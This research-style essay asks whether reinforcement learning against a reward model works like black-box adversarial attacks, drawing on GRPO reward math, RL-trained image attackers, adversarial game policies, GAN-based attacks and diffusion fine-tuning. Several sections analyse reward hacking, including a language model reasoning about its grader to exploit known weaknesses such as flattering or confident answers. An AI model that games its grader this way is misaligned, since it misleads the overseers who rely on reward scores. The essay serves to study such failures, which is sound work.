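Many policies train on a reward that is either 0 or 1, for example from a program that checks a maths answer or a model that judges each output pass or fail. This gives the policy the same kind of feedback that an attacker gets from a classifier's label. If the judge is a learned model, some outputs that should fail will pass, and the policy can find one only by sampling.

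An attacker on a classifier can always start from noise or a photograph of something else, because the hard part is getting close to the original image. The policy has no original to get close to, so if it had an equivalent starting point, its search would already be over.

Suppose every honest output to a prompt fails and the policy produces a fooling output with probability $p$. In a GRPO group of $G$ outputs, all the rewards are equal if every output fails or every output passes. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of this as

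$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

In such a group every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the policy. For groups of eight and a policy that hasn't changed yet, the formula gives the following:

| Probability of a fooling output | Groups that teach nothing | Average number of groups to the first useful one | Groups needed for a 95% chance of a useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 1.8 | 4 |
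| 0.01 | 92.3% | 12.9 | 38 |
| 0.0001 | 99.92% | 1,250 | 3,745 |

At a pass probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a point on the boundary, fewer than 1% of groups would be wasted. HopSkipJump uses a few dozen queries per step to stay near the boundary. A policy can't do the same, because its distribution determines what share of its samples pass.

When one output in eight does pass, it has a large effect. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives each passing output an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that passed. If one in eight passes, its advantage is $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6, as much as GRPO would give an output with an enormous graded score. Each of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

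The policy may lose some of its progress between successes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, the only part of the objective that still has an effect is the KL penalty, if there is one, which pulls the policy back towards its start. If $p$ is 0.0001, the first success takes about 1,250 groups on average, and it may not raise $p$ enough to make the next one come much sooner.

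Using many prompts can make up for some of this. If the same trick fools the reward model on every prompt, a training step with 128 prompts and eight outputs for each has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once, even when $p$ is 0.0001.

Real training runs waste many groups. Nie and colleagues trained a language model with 9 billion weights on school maths problems, using a version of GRPO with groups of four. Of 800 logged groups, 69% gave no gradient, although the formula predicts only 32% for a model that solves a quarter of the problems. The difference arises because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. Training with groups of four raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, whereas accuracy reached 81.7% with groups of eight.

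They also replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every correct answer counts as +1 and every wrong one as −1. Accuracy with groups of four rose to 73.8%. When every output in a group is wrong, this update lowers the probability of the sampled outputs and so raises the probability of all the others. Nie and colleagues prove that on average this makes success more likely, by an amount proportional to the gradient of $p$. The update helps less when the correct output is very rare, because the gradient is then small. If each output has its own logit, the derivative of $p$ with respect to the correct output's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.0001.

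A reward of 0 or 1 also changes which prompts lead the policy to exploit the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the policy learns as little from a group of outputs that are all right as from a group that are all wrong. On an easy prompt, a fooling output gets the same 1 as an honest answer, so it has no advantage. With graded scores, it could score far higher than the honest answers and displace them. On a prompt too hard for the policy to answer honestly, a fooling output may be the only one that gets a 1, in which case training reinforces only that output.

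### What a starting point and a score are worth

How much graded scores help depends on where the search starts, and they help little if the attacker already has a wrongly labelled picture. DPAttack's median of 39 queries is only about 3.5 times Square Attack's 11. At the boundary, the sign of a slope is nearly as useful as the slope.

A search that starts from ordinary inputs depends far more on scores. Adding slight noise to a photograph of a cat will almost never make the classifier label it "grand piano", so an attacker who sees only labels and has no picture of a piano gets no guidance. The NES attack used scores, so it could start from the original picture and follow changes in the target label's probability even while that probability was tiny. Having one picture with the target label makes up for much of the lack of scores.

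For a policy, the counterpart of that picture is a starting distribution that already contains some fooling outputs. If the policy produces them one time in ten, the lack of graded scores hardly matters, because more than half of all groups contain both fooling and non-fooling outputs. If it produces them one time in ten thousand, a pass-or-fail reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, and the objection that its search is too confined is strong. A reward model with graded scores weakens that objection, because nearly every group then contains score differences the policy can learn from. But those differences lead to a fooling output only if the outputs on the way to it also score better than the policy's usual ones.

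## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against image classifiers

NES, Square Attack and HopSkipJump attack each new picture from scratch, without using what earlier attacks revealed about the classifier. A policy trained on a reward model carries what it learns from one prompt to the next. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) built a classifier attack that also carries over what it learns. They used PPO to train a single policy, which they call an agent, to attack one picture after another.

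### How the agent attacks a picture

Each attack is an episode of many steps. At each step, the agent processes the current picture with its own image-recognition network, then chooses five pixel values and how much to change each one, up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The victim classifier then scores the new picture. The episode ends early if the classifier mislabels the picture.

Let $f(x)$ be a measure that rises as the victim loses confidence in the correct label of picture $x$. The first of two agents receives the reward

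$$r_t=f(x_{t+1})-f(x_t),$$

and a hard limit keeps the altered picture within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original, 0.5 in the main comparison. The second agent has no hard limit, but its reward also includes a charge for distortion.

The first agent's rewards over an episode add up to $f(x_T)-f(x_0)$, the change in $f$ from the first picture to the last. Without discounting, a slow attack would count as much as a fast one with the same total. PPO discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a gain that comes 100 steps later counts only 37% as much, which gives the agent a reason to use few queries.

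The agent is a score-based attacker. PPO collects steps from 32 attacks running in parallel, updates the agent's weights, and uses the updated agent for the next steps. Only these weights carry over from one picture to another.

### What the agent learned

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the agents attacked a ResNet-50 that classified 95.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with images drawn at random from a set of 5,000. Domico and colleagues report that, averaged over the two agents, the success rate rose by 19.4% and the median number of queries fell by 53.2% during training.

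They also compared trained and untrained agents on randomly chosen pictures, then tested the trained agents on pictures from a separate set. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries.

| Agent | Untrained | Trained | Trained, on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on distortion | 59.1%, 1,001 queries | 75.0%, 554 queries | 75%, 515 queries |
| Charge for distortion | 60.7%, 961 queries | 86.6%, 608 queries | 85%, 647 queries |

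The agent with the hard limit gives clearer evidence. The other agent's average distortion grew to 0.48 during training, so part of its improvement came from making larger changes to the images.

Both agents did about as well on unseen pictures as on training pictures. Memorising pictures would hardly have helped, since each one came up only about once on average in training. The agents must mostly have learned regularities in how this ResNet-50 responds to changes, such as which kinds of change lower its confidence on many pictures.

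However, an untrained agent already succeeded on about 59% of pictures. Any wrong label counted as a success, and nearly aimless changes often produced one. So the experiment shows that PPO can learn to reach common errors more reliably and in fewer queries, but it doesn't test whether PPO can find rare ones.

The revised version, from November 2025, covers two sets of pictures and adds two target models, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It reports smaller gains, with success rates rising by up to 13.2% over training and the average number of queries falling by up to 16.9%. The query figures are not directly comparable with the earlier version's, which used a median, because an average gives more weight to the pictures that take the most queries.

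### Against Square Attack

Square Attack doesn't improve with practice, so it is a useful fixed baseline. In the first version, it succeeded on 69.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a median of 784 queries. The two agents together averaged 65.6% and 1,279 queries over their first 100 episodes, and 82.2% and 831 queries over their last 100. By the end, their success rate was 13 percentage points higher than Square Attack's at similar distortion, but they still used slightly more queries.

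The revised version reports a larger lead over Square Attack on unseen images, with 17% more success and 31% fewer queries in the best case. But the agent's perturbations averaged 0.42 in length in that comparison, while Square Attack's averaged 0.30. Longer perturbations make success easier, so the comparison overstates what the agent gained by learning.

Square Attack also does far worse here than it usually does on CIFAR-10, mainly because the limit on distortion is tight. The usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a distortion with a total length of up to 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 allowed to the agent.

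### Searching afresh or learning first

A learned attack spends most of its queries before the attacks that matter. Suppose training costs $T$ queries, an attack by the trained policy then costs $q_{\text{trained}}$, and a fresh search costs $q_{\text{fresh}}$. Training saves queries overall only if the number of later attacks exceeds

$$\frac{T}{q_{\text{fresh}}-q_{\text{trained}}}.$$

Domico and colleagues don't give $T$, but 5,000 episodes of about 1,000 queries each would come to five million queries. Training cut the median for the agent with the hard limit from 1,001 queries to 554, which saves 447 per attack. At that rate, it would take about 11,000 attacks to save as many queries as training used. The first version's agents would never have saved queries compared with Square Attack, because they still used more per picture, and they improved on it only in success rate.

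*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) trains a new agent on each picture and stops as soon as the label changes. The attack, RIBA, samples perturbations from a normal distribution, as NES does, but learns the spread as well as the mean. It also trains a second, very small network, the critic, to predict a perturbation's score from those already tried. Between queries, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the sampling distribution 120 times.

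RIBA updates its distribution by following the critic's gradient, so it isn't a pure policy gradient method. It uses the pathwise derivative, with a learned model in place of the victim. This is another way to attack without the victim's input gradient, since an attacker with enough scores can fit a model to them and differentiate that model instead.

RIBA's results are a good measure of what untargeted per-picture attacks can do now. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, RIBA and Square Attack both fooled the network on every picture. RIBA needed a median of 50 queries and Square Attack 67. On an ImageNet vision transformer, with a limit of 0.05, RIBA again had the lower median (79 queries against 102) but a higher average (311 against 204). On Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median (31 against 66), which Krone and colleagues attribute to the stripes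 Square Attack starts with, which suit convolutional networks. On the hardest 5% of pictures for each attack, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779.

RIBA was also tested on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available, which had undergone adversarial training. It succeeded on 18% of 100 pictures, the same share as projected gradient descent, which had access to the network's weights. The sample is small, but the result agrees with older results on robust networks.

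A learned attack can use regularities that a single image doesn't reveal, and some of these hold for more than one classifier. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) trained small networks to choose the size and colour of Square Attack's squares. The network that sets the size takes as input only how far the attack has gone and how often recent changes have helped. They trained on one CIFAR-10 classifier, using its gradients, and then attacked other classifiers with queries alone. The learned choices lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.6% more than the hand-designed ones on other CIFAR-10 networks, and by up to 20% more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This shows that a learned search strategy can carry over to classifiers the attacker has never queried before, though it isn't evidence about policy gradient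 because the training was white-box.

In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) also train their attacker before using it. They report that it needs fewer queries on average than the leading methods, and that retraining classifiers on the images it altered made them considerably more robust.

### How close this comes to training on a reward model

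Among attacks on classifiers, a trained agent most closely resembles a policy learning from a reward model. The fixed victim classifier corresponds to the reward model, the images correspond to prompts, and PPO receives only numerical scores. The agent's weights combine evidence from thousands of images, so a trick that works on many of them keeps earning reward, while one that works on a single image may never come up again. Policy gradient on a reward model should likewise favour errors that many prompts share, and for those errors the number of queries per prompt matters less than the total across the run.

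The agent's task still differs from that of a language model trained against a reward model in three ways. After training, the agent still made several hundred attempts on a typical picture and stopped at the first success, while a language model that has learned to exploit a reward model must do so in a single answer, with no intermediate scores to correct it. The agent also edited real pictures in small steps and received a reward for each step, whereas a reward model usually scores only the finished text. Finally, the agent began with random weights, so training did not have to overcome an existing tendency to produce natural outputs.

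### Adversarial policies in games

PPO has learned to exploit opponents in simulated games even when it had almost no successes at first. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked robot players that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a player improves by competing against older versions of its opponent. The attacker controlled the opposing robot and could play the victim any number of times. It could observe the victim's actions but not its weights or internal activity. The victim didn't learn during the attack. PPO received one reward per game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

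In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers to play the blocker. After 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, the best attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker and less than 1% for a blocker that moved at random or not at all. This attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same attacker, so the attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw.

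PPO learned from a pass-or-fail reward here even though early successes were rare, over a run of many games. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Gleave said training took under 24 hours on a desktop computer.

The method was less effective where the attacker had less freedom. In sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It did very well against one victim but won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than normal opponents did. The method also did poorly with four-legged robots, whose joints give the attacker 15 numbers to vary instead of 24. Gleave told Filan that these robots are also harder to topple, so having fewer numbers to vary may not fully explain the poor results.

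He also expected victims that look several moves ahead to be much harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) later trained an attacker against KataGo, the Go program in Gleave and McLean's example. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and 72% when it examined ten million positions per move. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. An attacker with random weights would almost always have lost to the full system, so they started it against earlier versions and raised the difficulty as it began to win. The attacker learned by tree search, much as KataGo had, so the result is little evidence about policy gradient. It does show that starting against weaker versions is one way to give an attacker early successes when the target is hard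 to beat.

Attacking an opponent in a game differs from attacking a classifier or a reward model because the rules of the game, rather than a score from the victim, determine the attacker's reward. An attacker can therefore win without fooling its opponent. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim, a runner, against the attacker, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had, but it did so by lying in the way and tripping the runner.

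## The argument that a trained generator keeps its samples natural

Some people think the comparison between policy gradient and attacks on classifiers fails because generators are already trained to produce natural samples. Developers train a language model or image generator on human text or pictures first, so it begins reinforcement learning with a strong tendency to produce ordinary outputs. Nothing kept the attackers in these experiments close to natural inputs. NES can change every pixel freely, and the blocker that lay on the ground started from random weights.

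Commenters on the forum LessWrong debate the point in *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, which opens with the question of why a safe AI system would have to withstand adversarial inputs if nobody is attacking it. One commenter answers that the system's own planning acts as the attacker. A planner searches for the action that a learned value function scores highest, and if the function badly overrates some actions, the search will tend to find them. A second commenter disagrees, offering a face generator as a counterexample.

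### Ten thousand faces

Suppose a face classifier has many adversarial inputs. A search over all possible images for the highest face score would probably end at one of them, and it need not look like a face. Now suppose someone instead draws 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces, such as StyleGAN2 or a diffusion model, and keeps the five that score highest. The second commenter bets that all five will still be faces. The generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture, so the five are chosen only from pictures of faces, even though an adversarial image outside the sample might score far higher.

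In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, DaemonicSigil predicts that an unrestricted search for the image the discriminator rates most face-like would find something very strange and nonhuman, unlike the generator's own samples. Neither commenter reports trying it, but both predictions are plausible, because researchers who maximise a classifier's "dog" score over all pictures don't get a picture of a dog either.

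The second commenter applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. In the discussion, the actor is the policy and the critic is the learned judge of its actions. Suppose a critic would rate counterfeit money as highly as earned money, but the actor only ever earned money during training. The critic never scored an attempt at counterfeiting, so no update made counterfeiting more likely. Training reinforced whatever led to earned money. On this view, past scores shaped the actor, and nothing in it searches for outputs that the critic would overrate.

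This agrees with the policy gradient formula, in which an output that the policy has never sampled contributes nothing to the update. This objection is also harder to answer than the one about weak signals, because better use of the scores can make up for noise and high dimension but can't supply a score for an output that was never sampled.

The first commenter replies that choosing the best of 10,000 samples applies little selection, about 14 bits by the commenter's estimate ($\log_2 10{,}000$ is 13.3). This selection is safe if it takes more bits than that to make the generator produce an adversarial image, and the commenter concedes that the number needed may be very large. But the commenter expects that training the generator on the score will make it produce adversarial images if the score isn't robust.

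The other reply is that a policy can learn a critic's error from ordinary outputs. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, they get higher rewards than other diamonds throughout training, and the policy learns to favour blue. If the policy later has access to blue paint, it may start painting diamonds, even if it never sampled a painted diamond during training.

The same commenter thinks plain policy gradient is much less worrying. The commenter's reasoning is that gradients flowing from the critic into the actor carry information about the critic's weaknesses, whereas policy gradient seems closer to training a policy directly and needs far more samples. The attacks on classifiers cast doubt on a very similar inference. For continuous outputs, REINFORCE's expected update already contains the smoothed input gradient, so the two methods differ mainly in how many samples they need. The second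 commenter, for quite different reasons, says the source of the gradients makes almost no difference.

### How far selection moves a distribution

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure its effect, rank the generator's outputs by score, so that an output with rank $u=0.99$ beats 99% of them. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the selected distribution and the original is then

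$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is exact if no two outputs tie and an upper bound otherwise. For $n=10{,}000$ it is 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) Keeping the best five moves the distribution less. An output can be at most 10,000/5 = 2,000 times as likely among the five as it was in the generator, so the divergence is at most $\ln 2{,}000$, or 7.6 nats.

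The same kind of limit applies to errors in the classifier. Best-of-10,000 can't make any output more than 10,000 times as likely as before. If the generator produces an overrated non-face once in a billion samples, a batch of 10,000 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one, so the second commenter's bet looks safe.

But finding no errors in samples is poor evidence that none exist. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis (2024) describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and co-workers with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Their network learned to tell which sphere a point lay on and made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. Its boundary was still wrong along most of its axes, which implies that it mislabels some points lying exactly on the spheres. An attacker could search for those points, even though the random draws missed them. Davis grants that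 image generators reliably make natural faces, but argues that a score can be right on virtually all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

Training can amount to such a search because it repeats the selection. Suppose a developer keeps the best of eight outputs, retrains the generator until it reproduces the distribution of those winners exactly, and repeats. Two rounds are equivalent to keeping the best of 64 outputs from the original generator. Ten rounds are equivalent to keeping the best of $8^{10}$, just over a billion, and the limit on the divergence rises from 1.2 nats after one round to 19.8 after ten.

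No real run achieves this, because exact retraining would require the right probabilities even for outputs that never appeared in any batch. A network learns from the outputs it has drawn and generalises to similar ones. The calculation still shows that the limit on a single selection does not limit a sequence of selections.

### Optimal but practically never sampled

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy near its start, which might seem to restore the protection. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting policy, training maximises

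$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The policy that does best on this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

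Each output's starting probability is therefore multiplied by an exponential of its score. Take a kind of output that the starting policy produces with probability $10^{-9}$ and that the reward model scores 5 points above everything else. (The probability has to be that of the whole kind, since any particular long text is rarer than one in a billion.) With $\beta=0.2$, the exponential factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and the odds in favour of the overrated output become

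$$10^{-9}\times e^{5/0.2}\approx72\text{ to }1.$$

The optimal policy would produce the overrated output nearly 99% of the time. It would gain 4.9 points in score, more than the 4.1-point penalty for moving about 20.4 nats from its starting policy.

The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. At 0.25 the odds fall to about 1 to 2, and at 0.3 to about 1 to 58. A developer could in principle choose a $\beta$ high enough to remove the advantage of exploiting the error, but the right value depends on how large and how rare the reward model's worst errors are, which the developer doesn't know.

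The argument so far concerns the best policy under the objective, but policy gradient has to find that policy by sampling. A run that scores eight outputs for each of 128 prompts draws 1,024 samples per step. If the policy stayed at its starting distribution, the first overrated output would appear after nearly a million steps on average. Until then, training would settle among ordinary outputs, even though the optimum lay elsewhere.

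Outputs with intermediate scores can change this. Suppose the overrated output needs three unusual features at once, and each occurs independently in one output in a thousand. If the reward model raises the score only when all three are present, the policy has to sample the one-in-a-billion combination before training can reinforce it. If each feature instead adds a third of the 5 points by itself, each appears about once in every thousand samples, and training can make all three common separately. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy then includes each feature about 81% of the time and all three in just over half of its outputs. Training can reach that policy after thousands of samples instead of a billion.

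The face-generator argument is convincing for isolated errors, where an output scores low until it has every feature that triggers the error. It fails for errors that the policy can approach gradually, such as when the reward model already scores real diamonds slightly higher if they are bluer. Neither side offers evidence about which kind of error is more common in reward models.

### Searching inside a generator

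The argument also holds only if a generator's natural-looking samples are harmless. Attacks that search only among a generator's outputs test this. A GAN's generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. An attacker can fix the generator's weights, search over latent vectors, and query the target classifier with the resulting pictures, almost all of which look at least roughly natural.

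In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) describe an attack that uses only the classifier's label. They trained a GAN to turn latent vectors of 64 numbers into pictures of handwritten digits, and a second network to find the latent vector for a given picture. Starting from an ordinary test digit, the attack draws 5,000 latent vectors close to the digit's own, turns them into pictures and queries the classifier with each. If every label stays the same, it draws another 5,000 from slightly further out, and continues until a label changes.

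The attack continues until it finds a sample that changes the label, so it has no success rate to compare with those of the pixel attacks. Zhao and colleagues instead report how far it had to search in the latent space. On 100 test digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest that was 90.45% accurate and 1.61 for LeNet, a neural network that was 98.71% accurate. A typical latent vector has a length of about 8, so these samples lay fairly near the original digits. But the search widens by only 0.01 per round, so reaching a distance of 1.61 would take roughly 800,000 queries, although a faster version cut the time by a factor of four.

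People mostly accepted the results as natural in a small study with 20 pictures. They judged the digits made to fool the random forest to look handwritten in 88% of answers, and those made to fool LeNet in 71%. The method also worked on text, with a generator that turns vectors of 100 numbers into sentences. One classifier was used to predict whether a sentence followed from "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling." It correctly classified "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction, but when the attack changed the sentence to "The person is walking a dog", it classified the new sentence as following from the original statement about grilling.

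A changed label isn't always a mistake, though. The attack turned a "church" into a "tower" by sharpening the roof and narrowing the building, so the new image may actually show a tower. Zhao and colleagues assume that small movements in the latent space keep the true label and acknowledge that large ones may not.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used human judgments to deal with this problem. Their generator takes a latent vector and an intended label, such as 3. Their white-box attack changed the latent vector to make the target classifier give a wrong label, while a separate classifier checked that the picture still looked like a 3. Five people then labelled each picture, and the attack counted as a success only if most of them chose the intended label.

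They chose five targets that were robust to small changes in pixels. Two had certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that, for most pictures, no perturbation below a given size can change the label. The other three had undergone adversarial training.

| Target | Pictures | Goal | Success, search inside the generator | Success, small changes to pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certified defence | Handwritten digits | Untargeted | 86.6% | At most 35.0% |
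| Second certified defence | Handwritten digits | Untargeted | 88.8% | At most 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | Handwritten digits | Targeted | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial training | House numbers | Targeted | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| Adversarial training | Faces, labelled by sex | Targeted | 91.1% | 20.5% |

The last two columns measure different things, so they don't show that one search is stronger. In the certified tests, the classifier was wrong about every picture that Song and colleagues showed to people, so the success rate is the share that people put in the class the generator was meant to draw. The pixel attacks had to stay close to an existing picture and were all untargeted. The comparison does show that a network can resist small perturbations and still misclassify many natural-looking pictures.

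Song and colleagues took the digits that people could read but that had fooled an adversarially trained network, and gave them to an ordinary ResNet, which labelled 92.7% of them correctly. The search had therefore mostly found errors specific to the network under attack, rather than pictures that were simply hard to read.

The generator also did not keep every picture natural. People rejected more than a tenth of the digits made to fool the certified defences, and about half of those meant to be a 1. In a separate test, people shown a real digit and a generated digit picked out the generated one 77–78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

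The update formula for an image generator doesn't settle whether training on natural pictures suppresses the adversarial directions. These experiments show that some remain even when the attacker can't change the generator's weights. They are weaker evidence about how easily a search using only scores would find those directions, since Song and colleagues used gradients, and Zhao and colleagues used a very large number of queries just to find any wrong label.

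A generator can even make a black-box search easier, because its latent vector has far fewer dimensions than the picture. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) moves HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, from pixels to the latent space of StyleGAN2. The attacker uses the classifier's answer to each query to choose the next one, whereas the argument about 10,000 faces relies on pictures drawn at random from the same family of generator.

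### Changing the generator's weights

All these attacks keep the generator fixed, as best-of-$n$ does, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) comes closer to reinforcement learning by taking a GAN that has already learned to make natural pictures and training it further against the target classifier. About 80% of its attempts succeeded, a rate similar to that of Song and colleagues. Once trained, the generator produces each adversarial picture in a single pass through the network, without a search.

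The two methods differed much more when the classifier could adapt. Standard adversarial training quickly defended a classifier against the fixed generator. That generator can make only a limited range of pictures, and once the classifier has learned to label that range correctly, the search can no longer find pictures that fool it. The same defence failed against the generator that kept training, because further training could change the range of pictures it made.

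This supports the first commenter's distinction between selecting from a generator and training it. It is weaker evidence about policy gradient, because GAN training normally passes gradients through the network that scores the pictures. Text-to-image models trained using only a reward model's scores are a more direct test.

### Policies that reason about their grader

The argument so far assumes that the policy has to sample an error by chance before it can learn from it. A capable language model may not have to, because it was trained on a lot of text about how people and programs grade work, and it can write out its reasoning before it answers. If it infers what its grader probably rewards, it can produce a suitable answer on purpose, even if it has never sampled one like it.

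Reasoning raises the search's starting probability in the calculation above. Suppose that in one output in a hundred, a policy considers how its answer will be graded, and that one in ten of those outputs exploits a real weakness in the grader. The policy then exploits the grader once in a thousand samples, often enough for policy gradient to reinforce the exploit. Training can also reinforce the habit of considering the grader, which carries over to prompts where the grader has a different weakness.

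The two LessWrong commenters disagree about whether training would produce such a policy. The first thinks an actor will very likely develop parts that roughly predict how the critic will evaluate a situation. The second thinks a trained agent could come up with ways to exploit its critic but would have no particular reason to pursue them, because training rewarded it for doing the task.

Even if the first commenter is right, reasoning would not lead the policy to every error in a reward model. The policy could easily guess that the reward model prefers long, confident or flattering answers, because human graders are known to prefer them too. But general knowledge of graders would not help it guess that a particular string of gibberish scores highly, so it would still have to find that string by sampling.

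## Text-to-image models trained with and without the reward model's gradient

Image generation allows a direct test of the weak-signal and natural-sample objections to the classifier comparison. The reward model for a text-to-image generator is usually a differentiable network, so developers can train the same generator on the same reward either by policy gradient or by sending the reward model's input gradient back into the generator. In experiments since 2023, both methods have produced pictures that the reward model badly overrates, which is evidence that policy gradient can find a reward model's errors without using that model's gradient.

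The early experiments used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, 50 in most of these runs, until a compressed version of a picture remains. A separate decoder then turns this into pixels. Both kinds of training adjust the denoising network but not the decoder.

### Denoising steps as actions

Policy gradient needs the probability of each output, and nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by treating each denoising step as an action. They call the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_T$ the initial noise and $y_0$ the finished picture. At each step the network predicts a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size:

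$$y_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(y_t,t,x)+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The probability of a single step is then easy to calculate, and the update is REINFORCE summed over the steps:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\varepsilon_t\right].$$

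The second form holds because each step is Gaussian. It resembles the NES estimator, which also multiplies a score by the noise that led to it, but here the network's own derivative turns the product into a weight update. The reward model scores only the finished picture, and all 50 steps share that score.

Black and colleagues sampled 256 pictures per round, standardised the scores separately for each prompt, and trained the whole denoising network with PPO's clipping but no KL penalty. One of their rewards was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. As training raised this score, the policy's pictures of animals changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings.

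Training also produced pictures that the original model never made. Stable Diffusion had no success with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues think that training on such a prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. The model improved on these prompts because the run included other animals and activities. The new pictures were useful and didn't exploit the reward model, but an error could become common in the same way.

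### Sending the gradient through the sampler

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) use the pathwise derivative instead. Their method, DRaFT, backpropagates the reward model's input gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the network's weights.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduces AlignProp, which works the same way. Storing every intermediate value for 50 steps would take about a terabyte of memory. Both methods avoid this by recomputing most of the values as needed and by training low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. AlignProp's adapters have about 800,000 weights, compared with 800 million in the full network.

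Having the exact input gradient doesn't guarantee a good update. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps, the generator produced the same picture for every prompt within two epochs. Their method, AlignProp, therefore stops the backward pass after a random number of steps. Clark and colleagues found that gradients became too large over many steps. In their tests on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on about 800,000 human choices between pictures, Stable Diffusion scored 0.270 before training, 0.303 after training through all 50 steps, and 0.350 after training through only the last five.

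### Rewards reached and queries needed

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table gives average rewards after 100 epochs. Its HPSv2 scores are on a scale ten times as large as the one Clark and colleagues used.

| Reward model | Prompts | Before training | DDPO | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | Animals used in training | 5.73 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
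| LAION aesthetic | New animals | 5.64 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPSv2 | Used in training | 2.74 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPSv2 | New | 2.86 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

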